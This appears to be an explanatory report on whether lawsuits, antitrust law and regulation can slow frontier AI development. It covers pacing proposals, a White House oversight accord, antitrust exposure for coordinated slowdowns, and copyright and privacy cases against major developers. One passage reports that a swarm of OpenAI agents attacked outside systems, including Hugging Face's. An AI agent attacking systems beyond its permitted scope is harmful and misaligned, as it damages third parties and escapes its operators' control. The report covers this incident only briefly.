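People who favor a common rule for all developers over lawsuits think litigation is too slow and affects companies too unevenly to change the pace of AI development. Supporters and critics of lawsuits, by contrast, both tend to assume that it has a large effect.

The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which began in 2023, shows how slowly litigation can move. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) reports that the case went from docket entry 1,082 to entry 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition, in the first months of 2026. In the first three months of that year, Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

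Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, also thinks delay makes judges less willing to issue a ruling that would badly damage the industry, because more businesses and investors come to depend on AI in the meantime. If so, a long case is unlikely to end in an order that would slow development.

Courts can move fast when someone asks for urgent relief. A federal judge quickly blocked the Department of Defense from labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. But that order protected a developer, and a judge would probably hesitate much longer before ordering one to stop.

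### The employees' letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. They warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

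The letter's signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would require. They did not specify the tools or call for an immediate slowdown. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios. This makes it weaker evidence of a staff revolt, but stronger evidence that the companies themselves wanted someone to impose a limit on all of them.

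The AI Futures Project defines "pacing" as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability, which means delaying development. The government holds on Anthropic and OpenAI models that Fortune (2026) described alongside the letter were much narrower, because they restricted access to particular models.

### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside systems, including those of the AI infrastructure company Hugging Face. Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two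 of safety research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It could not carry out the other two alone, and Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging".

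Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with the proposals the same day, according to the Associated Press, but this did not bind their companies to do anything.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit speed by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

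The wait would delay the next model by less than the full waiting period, because researchers could keep working with the older model. If the new model would make research *k* times as fast, a wait of *w* days would delay the next model by *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would therefore cause a delay of 30 to 45 days if the new model doubled the speed of research, and 54 to 81 days if it made research ten times as fast. The rule would have the most effect when AI was speeding up its own development the most, which is when Amodei most wants a limit.

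Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. Parekh reports that the company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack.

The claim that no company can slow down alone is too strong. But Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one it wants the law to impose on everyone. That fits the weaker claim that a company will accept much more delay if its rivals have to accept it too. These pauses also don't show that the frontier as a whole moved more slowly, because the other companies were free to continue.

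### An accord without a speed limit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, deals with oversight instead of speed. Mascellino describes four layers of oversight. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outsider should assess the controls, and a committee of the board should oversee the whole system and make sure the company fixes any problems.

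These checks could delay a model if an auditor found a serious fault and the board insisted on a repair. But a company could repair one model while training the next. The accord has no penalty for companies that ignore it, and President Trump described it only as "morally binding".

Its supporters disagreed about what should come next. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text allows for later laws.

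Making a rule compulsory would not be enough to slow developers down, either. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, already requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the law sets no minimum safety standards, as LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* and its accompanying guidance for technical staff explain, so a developer can comply without slowing down.

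### Antitrust law and joint restraint

AI companies that agree among themselves to slow development may violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price-fixing is the familiar example, but an agreement to improve products more slowly can also harm customers. Good intentions are not always a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

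On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies made their agreement largely through the essay and the other executives' replies to it, and that paid subscriptions will be worth less as a result.

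*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that the government might need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work. The plaintiffs can use the first remark to argue that the companies knew of the legal risk, and the second to argue that they went ahead anyway.

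No ruling in the case was publicly known by early December 2026. The plaintiffs will probably struggle most to prove that an agreement exists. Executives can praise the same proposal on the same day without promising each other anything, and a company that decides on its own to slow down is not conspiring. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if companies control safety through "private self-serving agreements". He does not defend fast development itself.

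Even a weak antitrust suit could intensify the race without delaying any models. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so a cautious company lawyer may tell executives not to discuss training schedules with rivals. Each company would then have to guess whether the others were slowing down, and might keep going for fear that they weren't.

It is hard to tell whether this has happened. Anthropic later waited unilaterally and proposed legislation, both legally safer than a pact. But Amodei had raised the antitrust problem before anyone sued, so Anthropic might have done the same anyway.

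Lawyers also disagree about how much antitrust law obstructs safety coordination. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a harder case, an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities, counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

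In *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Mills (2026) reports that a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would create a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats. Such an exemption might not protect an agreement to train more slowly, which is very different from sharing a warning about an attack. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would avoid this problem, because companies that each obey a statute don't need an agreement with one another. This is one of the better arguments for legislation over voluntary coordination.

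### Who would benefit from a common rule

The companies asking for common rules also stand to gain if new competitors stay out. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Mills reports the accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI made their proposals partly to protect their position against smaller rivals.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts the warning by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. The companies may also not accept strict rules. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

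How much incumbents would gain depends on the rule. Small companies would find audits and embedded evaluators harder to afford, unless the law covered only the largest developers. A waiting period that applied equally to the leader and its close rivals could let the leader keep its position with less effort.

That would give a company in Anthropic's position an advantage, but the rule could still slow development. A waiting period could protect the leading companies' profits while giving safety researchers more time, so the objection is mostly about who should write and enforce the rule.

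### If Congress does not act

The complaint that courts are too slow also applies to legislatures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

Binding rules face obstacles besides slowness. The Trump administration has resisted binding limits, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Investors also have a lot to lose. Axios estimated in the summer that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. That dependence makes judges reluctant to damage the industry and could easily make lawmakers reluctant too.

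If Congress never passes a rule binding every developer, litigation may be the only outside means of slowing AI development in the United States. Supporters of lawsuits can fairly say that a weak limit is better than none, provided it does not make the race worse. Some plaintiffs also seek something close to a common rule. If the nonprofits that sued five leading companies in November won, the court's order would bind most frontier AI developers in the United States at once.

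Lawsuits might also make legislation more likely. A company facing contradictory rulings in many courts could come to prefer a single federal standard. Wilf-Townsend recommends that lawmakers consider clear boundaries for liability, outside auditors and faster court procedures. A company might accept a limit on how fast it develops AI in exchange for that kind of certainty. This is speculative, and companies could just as well lobby for protection from lawsuits without accepting any such limit.

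### Bringing China in

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project thinks it may still make sense to begin with domestic regulation, although its longer plan, *AI 2040*, puts international coordination first. Beginning with domestic regulation would let the United States test how it measures and enforces a limit, though it might reduce the country's lead.

Under Amodei's plan, the United States would put pressure on China by restricting chip exports, cracking down on distillation and tightening security at American labs. It would also seek a deal with China in which both countries would ban certain dangerous uses, test models before release and limit recursive self-improvement. The two governments could pause development together if the risks grew too high.

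LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that the two halves of this plan conflict. China has fewer advanced chips, so its best chance of catching up may be to use AI to discover more efficient algorithms. If it accepted a limit on that research while the United States kept restricting its access to chips, it would be agreeing to stay behind. LawAI therefore proposes that China accept a ban on recursive self-improvement in exchange for equal access to the world's chip supply. The United States would keep its export controls until then, as leverage.

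The comparison is with Cold War arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted roughly equal arsenals because neither would agree to permanent inferiority. LawAI concedes that parity would be unpopular in Washington and that Chinese systems could catch up or take the lead. The United States can resume export controls if China breaks the deal, but it can't take back chips that have already arrived. Delivering the chips in stages, after inspectors had checked compliance, would reduce that risk, though inspectors would need a reliable way to detect secret AI research inside a data centre.

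The politics are difficult in China too. In September, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China had called the American slowdown campaign a "Cold War tactic". The two governments have at least begun work on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a smaller measure that requires neither country to slow down. Amodei's November essay welcomes the White House's steps to set it up.

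## Have copyright and privacy cases delayed frontier models?

No public record shows that a copyright or privacy case has stopped Google, Anthropic or OpenAI from training its next model, though either kind of case could in principle do so. Copyright owners object when companies copy books, articles and songs to train models. Privacy regulators object when companies collect personal information for training, or mishandle what users type into a chatbot. Copyright litigation has cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, and privacy proceedings have kept finished products out of European countries for between four weeks and about nine months.

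### Releases and legal events since 2023

The table lists major releases by the three leading American developers next to the main legal events of the same quarter. It leaves out most small and specialised models.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Legal events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | GPT-4, 14 Mar | Claude, 14 Mar | Bard, 21 Mar | Italy orders limits on ChatGPT, 30 Mar |
| 2023 Q2 | – | – | PaLM 2, 10 May | ChatGPT returns to Italy, 28 Apr |
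| 2023 Q3 | – | Claude 2, 11 Jul | – | Authors sue Meta (*Kadrey*), Jul; Bard reaches the EU, 13 Jul |
| 2023 Q4 | GPT-4 Turbo, 6 Nov | – | Gemini 1.0, 6 Dec | New York Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft, 27 Dec |
| 2024 Q1 | – | Claude 3, 4 Mar | Gemini 1.5, 15 Feb | Italy accuses OpenAI of privacy breaches, 29 Jan |
| 2024 Q2 | GPT-4o, 13 May | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 Jun | – | Meta pauses its European AI plans, 14 Jun |
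| 2024 Q3 | o1-preview, 12 Sep | – | – | Authors sue Anthropic (*Bartz*), Aug |
| 2024 Q4 | o1, 5 Dec | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 Oct | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental), Dec | Italy fines OpenAI €15 million, 20 Dec |
| 2025 Q1 | GPT-4.5, 27 Feb | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 Mar | ROSS loses on fair use, 11 Feb; Meta AI reaches the EU, 20 Mar |
| 2025 Q2 | o3, 16 Apr | Claude 4, 22 May | – | Court orders OpenAI to keep chat logs, 13 May; *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings, 23 and 25 Jun |
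| 2025 Q3 | GPT-5, 7 Aug | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 Aug; Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep | – | *Bartz* settlement wins preliminary approval, 25 Sep |
| 2025 Q4 | GPT-5.1, 12 Nov; GPT-5.2, 11 Dec | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov | German court rules against OpenAI (*GEMA*), 11 Nov |
| 2026 Q1 | GPT-5.4, 5 Mar | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb | Judge upholds order to hand over 20 million chat logs, 5 Jan |
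| 2026 Q2 | GPT-5.5, 23 Apr | Claude Mythos Preview (restricted), 7 Apr; Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 19 May | New York Times case passes 1,300 docket entries by May |
| 2026 Q3 | GPT-6 Sol, 22 Sep | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 Sep | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2 Sep | *Bartz* settlement wins final approval, 20 Jul; ROSS loses its appeal, 29 Sep |
| 2026 Q4, to 5 Dec | GPT-6.2 Astra, 18 Nov | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 Nov | Gemini 4 Argon, 13 Oct; Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 Nov | Suits against OpenAI still pending |

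Releases became more frequent as the lawsuits multiplied. Anthropic has two releases listed for 2023, three for 2024 and five for 2025, when it lost a ruling over pirated books and agreed to pay for them. Developers have moved towards smaller, more frequent updates, so the count overstates how much faster their models are improving.

A model delay that closely follows a legal event may have another cause. On 3 April 2025 a federal panel combined the copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, and the next day Sam Altman announced that GPT-5 would arrive later than planned. He gave technical reasons, saying that OpenAI had found it harder than expected to integrate everything into one model and thought it could make GPT-5 much better.

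After Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, Google took 236 days to make another model of that class generally available, and neither copyright nor privacy seems to explain the gap. Evertune, a company that tracks AI releases, notes that Google was already using a Gemini 3.5 Pro internally in May and planned to release it more widely. A company can therefore use a stronger model internally for months between public releases.

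### Books that Anthropic pirated

*Bartz v. Anthropic* led to the largest payment, a $1.5 billion settlement. Three authors sued in August 2024 over books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that Anthropic could train on books it had legally bought but had no right to the pirated copies, as JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains. Anthropic therefore won on training, the question that mattered most for its future models.

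Anthropic could have acquired the books more slowly, by buying them. Judge Alsup quoted Dario Amodei on wanting to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of dealing with publishers. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Had it done that from the start, copyright law might have delayed its early models. Instead it took the books first and faced the lawsuit years later, when it was much richer.

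After the ruling, Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of a large class of copyright owners, which greatly increased the possible damages. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works and cites statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, damages would have been about $362 million. Anthropic agreed to pay roughly $3,000 per work, before lawyers' fees.

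It also agreed to destroy its copies of the pirated files, but it kept the models. The settlement therefore avoided the remedy that would have slowed development most, an order to withdraw a model and retrain it without the disputed books.

The settlement also did not give Anthropic permission for later training. The class gave up claims about past copying as an input to AI, but kept claims about what the models produce and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as the end date of that model's training data, so the company was still using new material months after the settlement's protection ended. It presumably expected to win on fair use, or thought it could afford another settlement.

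The cases have not visibly delayed any model release. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 four days after its copyright settlement with authors won preliminary approval, and another flagship model four days after final approval. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the general release of Fable 5.1 less than six weeks later. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls the settlement the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit and notes that several people have appealed. The appeals could delay payments to authors, but they don't stop Anthropic from training models.

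### How much $1.5 billion was to Anthropic

When Anthropic agreed to the settlement in August 2025, its annual revenue rate had only just passed $5 billion, so the settlement was worth about 110 days of revenue. It looks small compared with Anthropic's present revenue. Wilf-Townsend gives revenue rates for the months before and after the agreement, and Parekh gives the rate for November 2026.

| Date | Annual revenue rate | Days of revenue needed to pay $1.5 billion |
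|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $4 billion | 137 |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 61 |
| End of March 2026 | Nearly $20 billion | About 27 |
| November 2026 | $81 billion | 7 |

Anthropic could also pay in four instalments. According to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*, $300 million was due by October 2025, another $300 million after final approval, $450 million in September 2026, and $450 million in September 2027. The last instalment equals about two days of Anthropic's revenue at the November 2026 rate.

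The technology writer Ed Zitron reported that Anthropic spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud in the first nine months of 2025, or about $296 million a month. The first instalment of the settlement was therefore equal to about one month of that spending, and the whole settlement to about five months. A company short of cash might have had to delay a training run to pay it.

Anthropic was not short of cash. It announced a $13 billion funding round on 2 September 2025, a week after the parties disclosed their settlement. Investors may have demanded better terms because of the case, but they still invested. Anthropic's 2026 computing agreements are worth up to $517 billion, more than 300 times the settlement.

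Outsiders can't tell whether paying the authors the first $300 million instalment delayed Anthropic's next model, because they don't know whether Anthropic could have bought more chips with the money. If it could have, the payment meant it did somewhat less research. If suppliers had no more chips to deliver that autumn, the payment probably made little difference to the next model.

Obeying the law would have cost far less than breaking it. A second-hand copy of every work on the list, at $20 each, would have cost less than $10 million in total, though scanning would have added to that. *Bartz* is therefore weak evidence that copyright can hold back a frontier developer. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer with enough money can buy the books and continue. A ruling that required a licence for each book would be much harder to comply with.

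### Meta's narrow win

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal district decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books. Chhabria ruled that the training was fair use on the evidence in the case.

A model trained on novels can produce endless competing novels, and Chhabria thought this harm to the market would defeat a fair use defence in many cases. The thirteen authors lost to Meta because they had produced no meaningful evidence of this harm. They had not sued on behalf of a class, so other authors could still sue with better evidence. A separate claim, that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them, survived the ruling.

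The training claim cost Meta legal fees but no damages. Meta released Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4 while the claim was pending. The largest version of Llama 4 was delayed in 2025, but press reports attributed the delay to its disappointing performance rather than the lawsuit. Meta's managers, like Anthropic's, had considered licensing books and then turned to pirate libraries, so the company had already avoided the delay that licensing would have caused.

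### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York Times accused OpenAI and Microsoft of copying millions of its articles and offering a chatbot that could reproduce some of them almost word for word. Other newspapers and many authors made similar claims. Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed in April 2025, but the cases were still pending in November 2026. Wilf-Townsend wrote that spring that the Times case was nowhere near resolution even in the trial court, and that an appeal would likely follow.

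OpenAI has not published its legal costs. The Times reported that it spent $10.8 million on generative AI litigation in 2024. Even if OpenAI spent ten times as much that year, that would have been about 3 percent of its reported revenue of $3.7 billion.

The most intrusive order in the litigation came on 13 May 2025, when Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers suspected that people were using ChatGPT to get around paywalls, and that evidence of this was lost whenever a user deleted a chat. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but it now had to keep them indefinitely, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

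The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, the ordinary paid plans, and many developers who built products on OpenAI's models. It exempted the versions for large companies and universities. OpenAI appealed to Judge Stein and lost in June. Its duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September, 136 days after the order, though it had to keep much of what it had already saved.

Storage was probably the smallest part of the burden. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day that summer. At 5 kilobytes of text per exchange, 136 days of chats would fill about 1,700 terabytes and cost roughly $34,000 a month to store at $20 per terabyte. Images and uploaded files would add a lot to this. The harder work was to change systems designed to delete data, keep the saved chats separate, and restrict who could open them. That would have occupied security and privacy engineers more than the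 people training models.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on the 86th day of the order. The order probably did not delay the model much, since it did not limit what OpenAI could train or sell.

A second dispute followed over which chats the publishers could see. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The order put users' trust in OpenAI at greater risk than the company's research schedule. Customers who fear that a newspaper's lawyers may read their chats have a reason to choose another chatbot, even if OpenAI removes their names.

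### GEMA and the songs inside a model

European copyright law could threaten models more directly. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT could reproduce much of the lyrics in response to simple requests.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that a memorised text inside a model is a copy, even though it exists only as numerical values spread across the network. It also held that memorisation fell outside the exception in European law that allows some copying for text and data mining. The court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement, disclose information about its use of the lyrics, and pay damages, with the amount still to be settled. The decision could be appealed.

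OpenAI released GPT-5.1 the next day. The case had concerned older models, and a company can block nine songs by filtering its chatbot's output. But the court's reasoning could have much wider effects. If the model itself contains illegal copies, a filter doesn't remove them, and a court might eventually require a developer to retrain the model or stop offering it in Germany. The parties would almost certainly agree on a licence for a few songs before that happened, but licensing millions of works with unknown owners would be much harder.

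A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion about a Stability AI image model. It found that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures used to train it. Developers therefore have a legal reason to care where they train and sell a model, but neither case shows that any developer has delayed a frontier model in response.

### ROSS and the smaller companies

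The company most clearly harmed by an AI copyright suit was ROSS Intelligence, a small company that made a legal search engine. ROSS wanted lawyers to be able to ask questions in ordinary language and get relevant passages from judges' opinions. To train the search engine, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with several passages graded from very relevant to irrelevant. The contractor's writers took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service.

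Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in May 2020. That December ROSS announced that it would close, because the lawsuit had prevented it from raising money, and it shut down its product the following month. ROSS had not yet lost on any of the copyright questions.

Years later, in February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected ROSS's fair use defence. Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) describes this as the first American ruling on fair use in AI litigation. A federal appeals court agreed on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had copied 2,243 headnotes to build a direct competitor to Westlaw, and had advertised its product by comparing the two.

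Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* notes that no American appeals court had previously decided whether AI training can be fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court damaged fair use and misapplied the rule that copyright does not protect a phrase when there are very few ways to express the idea. The rule is relevant because a headnote often follows a judge's own wording.

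The decision settles little for frontier developers. ROSS's system retrieved existing passages rather than generating text, and Sag (2025) had already called the technology a niche application in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*. The reasoning would most threaten a large developer whose model replaces the publication it learned from, such as a legal database or a news service.

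Music generators have also had to change. Udio settled with Universal Music in October 2025 and stopped letting users download the songs they made. The next month Suno made a deal with Warner Music and agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones. Frontier developers have made no comparable concession over their main models.

The Foundation for American Innovation predicted in 2024 that lawsuits would do the most damage to companies with limited resources, and ROSS fits that prediction well. Its forecast for the leaders has been less accurate so far. The foundation calculated that Nvidia could owe $29.5 billion, but at the *Bartz* price of about $3,000 per work, the total would be around $590 million. Copyright suits have multiplied, as the foundation expected, from more than 30 in its count to 105 in the spring of 2026. But no American court has yet made the ruling it feared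 most, that training a generative model on lawfully obtained text is illegal, so its central warning remains untested.

### Italy, Bard and Meta AI

Privacy regulators have delayed products more visibly than copyright courts have. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It found no legal basis for collecting so much personal information to train ChatGPT. It also cited OpenAI's lack of age checks and a recent bug that had exposed some users' details to others.

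OpenAI cut off Italian users the next day. It restored the service 28 days later, on 28 April, after adding clearer privacy notices, an age check, and a form that Europeans could use to object to training on their data. OpenAI did not have to withdraw or retrain GPT-4, and it kept selling the model everywhere else.

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI called this nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period, which implies revenue of about €750,000. Losing a market of that size for four weeks could not have hurt a company backed by Microsoft much.

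Google released Bard in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023. By May it had opened the chatbot to 180 countries and territories, but none in the European Union. It planned to launch there in mid-June but postponed the launch after the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google for the whole EU, objected that it had received too little information about the privacy risks. Bard launched in the EU on 13 July, 114 days after its American release, but the regulator's intervention accounts for only about 30 of those days.

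Britain kept nearly the same data protection law after leaving the EU, yet Bard reached British users on its first day. The text of the law therefore can't by itself explain the difference in timing. Google may have expected stricter enforcement in Dublin, or it may have wanted to begin in English.

Anthropic's consumer chatbot, Claude, took even longer to reach the EU, opening there about ten months after its July 2023 public launch in the United States and Britain. No regulator had publicly ordered Anthropic to wait. A company may delay a launch because it expects questions from a regulator, lacks staff, or has enough customers at home.

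Meta's delay was the longest of those with a clear regulatory cause. It had planned to start training on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU on 26 June 2024. Privacy campaigners filed complaints in eleven countries, and the Irish regulator asked Meta to wait. On 14 June Meta postponed the training and said it could not launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe without the data.

Meta was still able to launch Meta AI in Europe without training it on European users' posts. It released a more limited text chatbot there on 20 March 2025, 279 days after the pause. Meta began training on the posts on 27 May 2025, 335 days later than planned and four days after a German court refused to block the training.

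### What Europe has missed since 2025

Developers have continued to hold products back from Europe, often without any order from a regulator. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU and Britain on 28 February 2025, 81 days later. In April 2025 it gave ChatGPT a much longer memory of past conversations, but at first not in the EU, Britain or Switzerland. It also left those places out at first when it launched ChatGPT Health, which discusses users' medical information, in January 2026. People in most other places could join through a waiting list.

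Memory and health features depend on unusually personal data, so privacy law is a plausible reason for both decisions. It is less plausible that privacy law explains every absence. Evertune lists a Claude app from October 2026 that watches a user's other apps and suggests actions. Anthropic offered the preview only to subscribers in the United States, so Canadians and Australians also had to wait. Many companies launch first in their home country for reasons unrelated to European regulators.

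Meta has withheld whole models from the EU. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, there because regulation was unpredictable. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not allow individuals living in the EU or companies with their main office there to use the model, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with it. The licence substantially restricted European developers, but it applied to a model that already existed.

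OpenAI and Google have treated their main models differently. OpenAI offered GPT-5 to Europeans on the day it came out. Evertune's mid-2026 entries mark several features as limited to the United States, but none describes a flagship model withheld from Europe alone. That is weak evidence, because the entries are short and do not always record where a product is available.

### When a regional delay reaches the laboratory

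A late launch in Europe delays development only if it deprives the company of money, data or staff time that it needs for its next model. One can look for this effect in the European cases because some regulators interfered with training data as well as products.

Ireland's data protection regulator went to court over the use of European posts on X to train Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI. On 8 August 2024, X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected since May, and xAI released Grok-2 five days later. xAI must have finished most of the training before the agreement, so the release shows only that the agreement did not stop a nearly complete model, and it could still have affected a later one.

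Meta's 335 days without training on European posts are a better test because they were long enough to cover the development of several models. Meta released Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 during that time. It had argued that European posts would teach its models local languages, humour and customs. Without those posts, an assistant might have served Danes or Greeks less well, but there is little reason to think Meta needed them to improve its models at programming or mathematics.

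A privacy order in one country can also lead a company to build features for users worldwide. Shortly before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave all users a setting to turn off chat history and keep those conversations out of training. If the engineers who built it would otherwise have worked on GPT-4's successor, Italy's order took some time from that model's development, but privacy controls and model training usually need different people.

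European rules also apply to Chinese companies. In January 2025 Italy's regulator ordered a block on the chatbot DeepSeek after the company gave answers about its data practices that the regulator found wholly inadequate. Delays like these help a rival only if it can offer a replacement, which DeepSeek could not lawfully do in Italy.

### What steady releases can hide

Copyright and privacy cases may have delayed frontier models even if the timeline shows no slowdown. Suppose a developer used to release a model every 90 days, and AI programming tools then cut the work to 60. If legal checks add ten days, the company will release a model every 70 days. Outsiders will see it speeding up, even though each model takes ten days longer than it would have without the checks.

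Ordinary variation could also hide a delay of that size. The OpenAI releases in the table from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 came 29 to 97 days apart, so a two-week legal delay would not stand out. A six-month delay probably would, unless the company had filled the gap with smaller updates. The timeline is therefore better evidence against a long stoppage than against a series of short delays.

No leading developer can serve as a clean comparison, because copyright owners have sued Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and all three are subject to European privacy law. If lawsuits slowed them equally, comparing their release dates would not reveal the delay. Musk's suit over control of OpenAI and the government's holds on releases in 2026 make the dates even harder to interpret.

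Legal risk can burden developers without causing a lawsuit or a late launch. The Information reported in 2023 that Google had lawyers filter possibly copyrighted material out of the YouTube transcripts it was using to train Gemini. Google still announced Gemini that December, within the "late 2023" target The Information had reported in August. The filtering may have made the model slightly worse or taken up people's time without delaying the launch. OpenAI's licence for News Corp's articles, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, is also a cost of legal risk, though OpenAI gets current news for its chatbot in return.

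Wilf-Townsend sees no obvious harm to developers from the long uncertainty over copyright, but warns that legal uncertainty could discourage other organisations from using AI. A hospital that can't tell who would pay for an AI system's mistake may decide not to use one. In that case, legal risk slows the use of AI while developers continue to build stronger models.

The copyright suits may eventually produce better evidence of delays, such as a message asking engineers to remove a set of books and start again. Discovery in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* has already revealed how Anthropic and Meta weighed the slow process of licensing books against the speed of downloading them.

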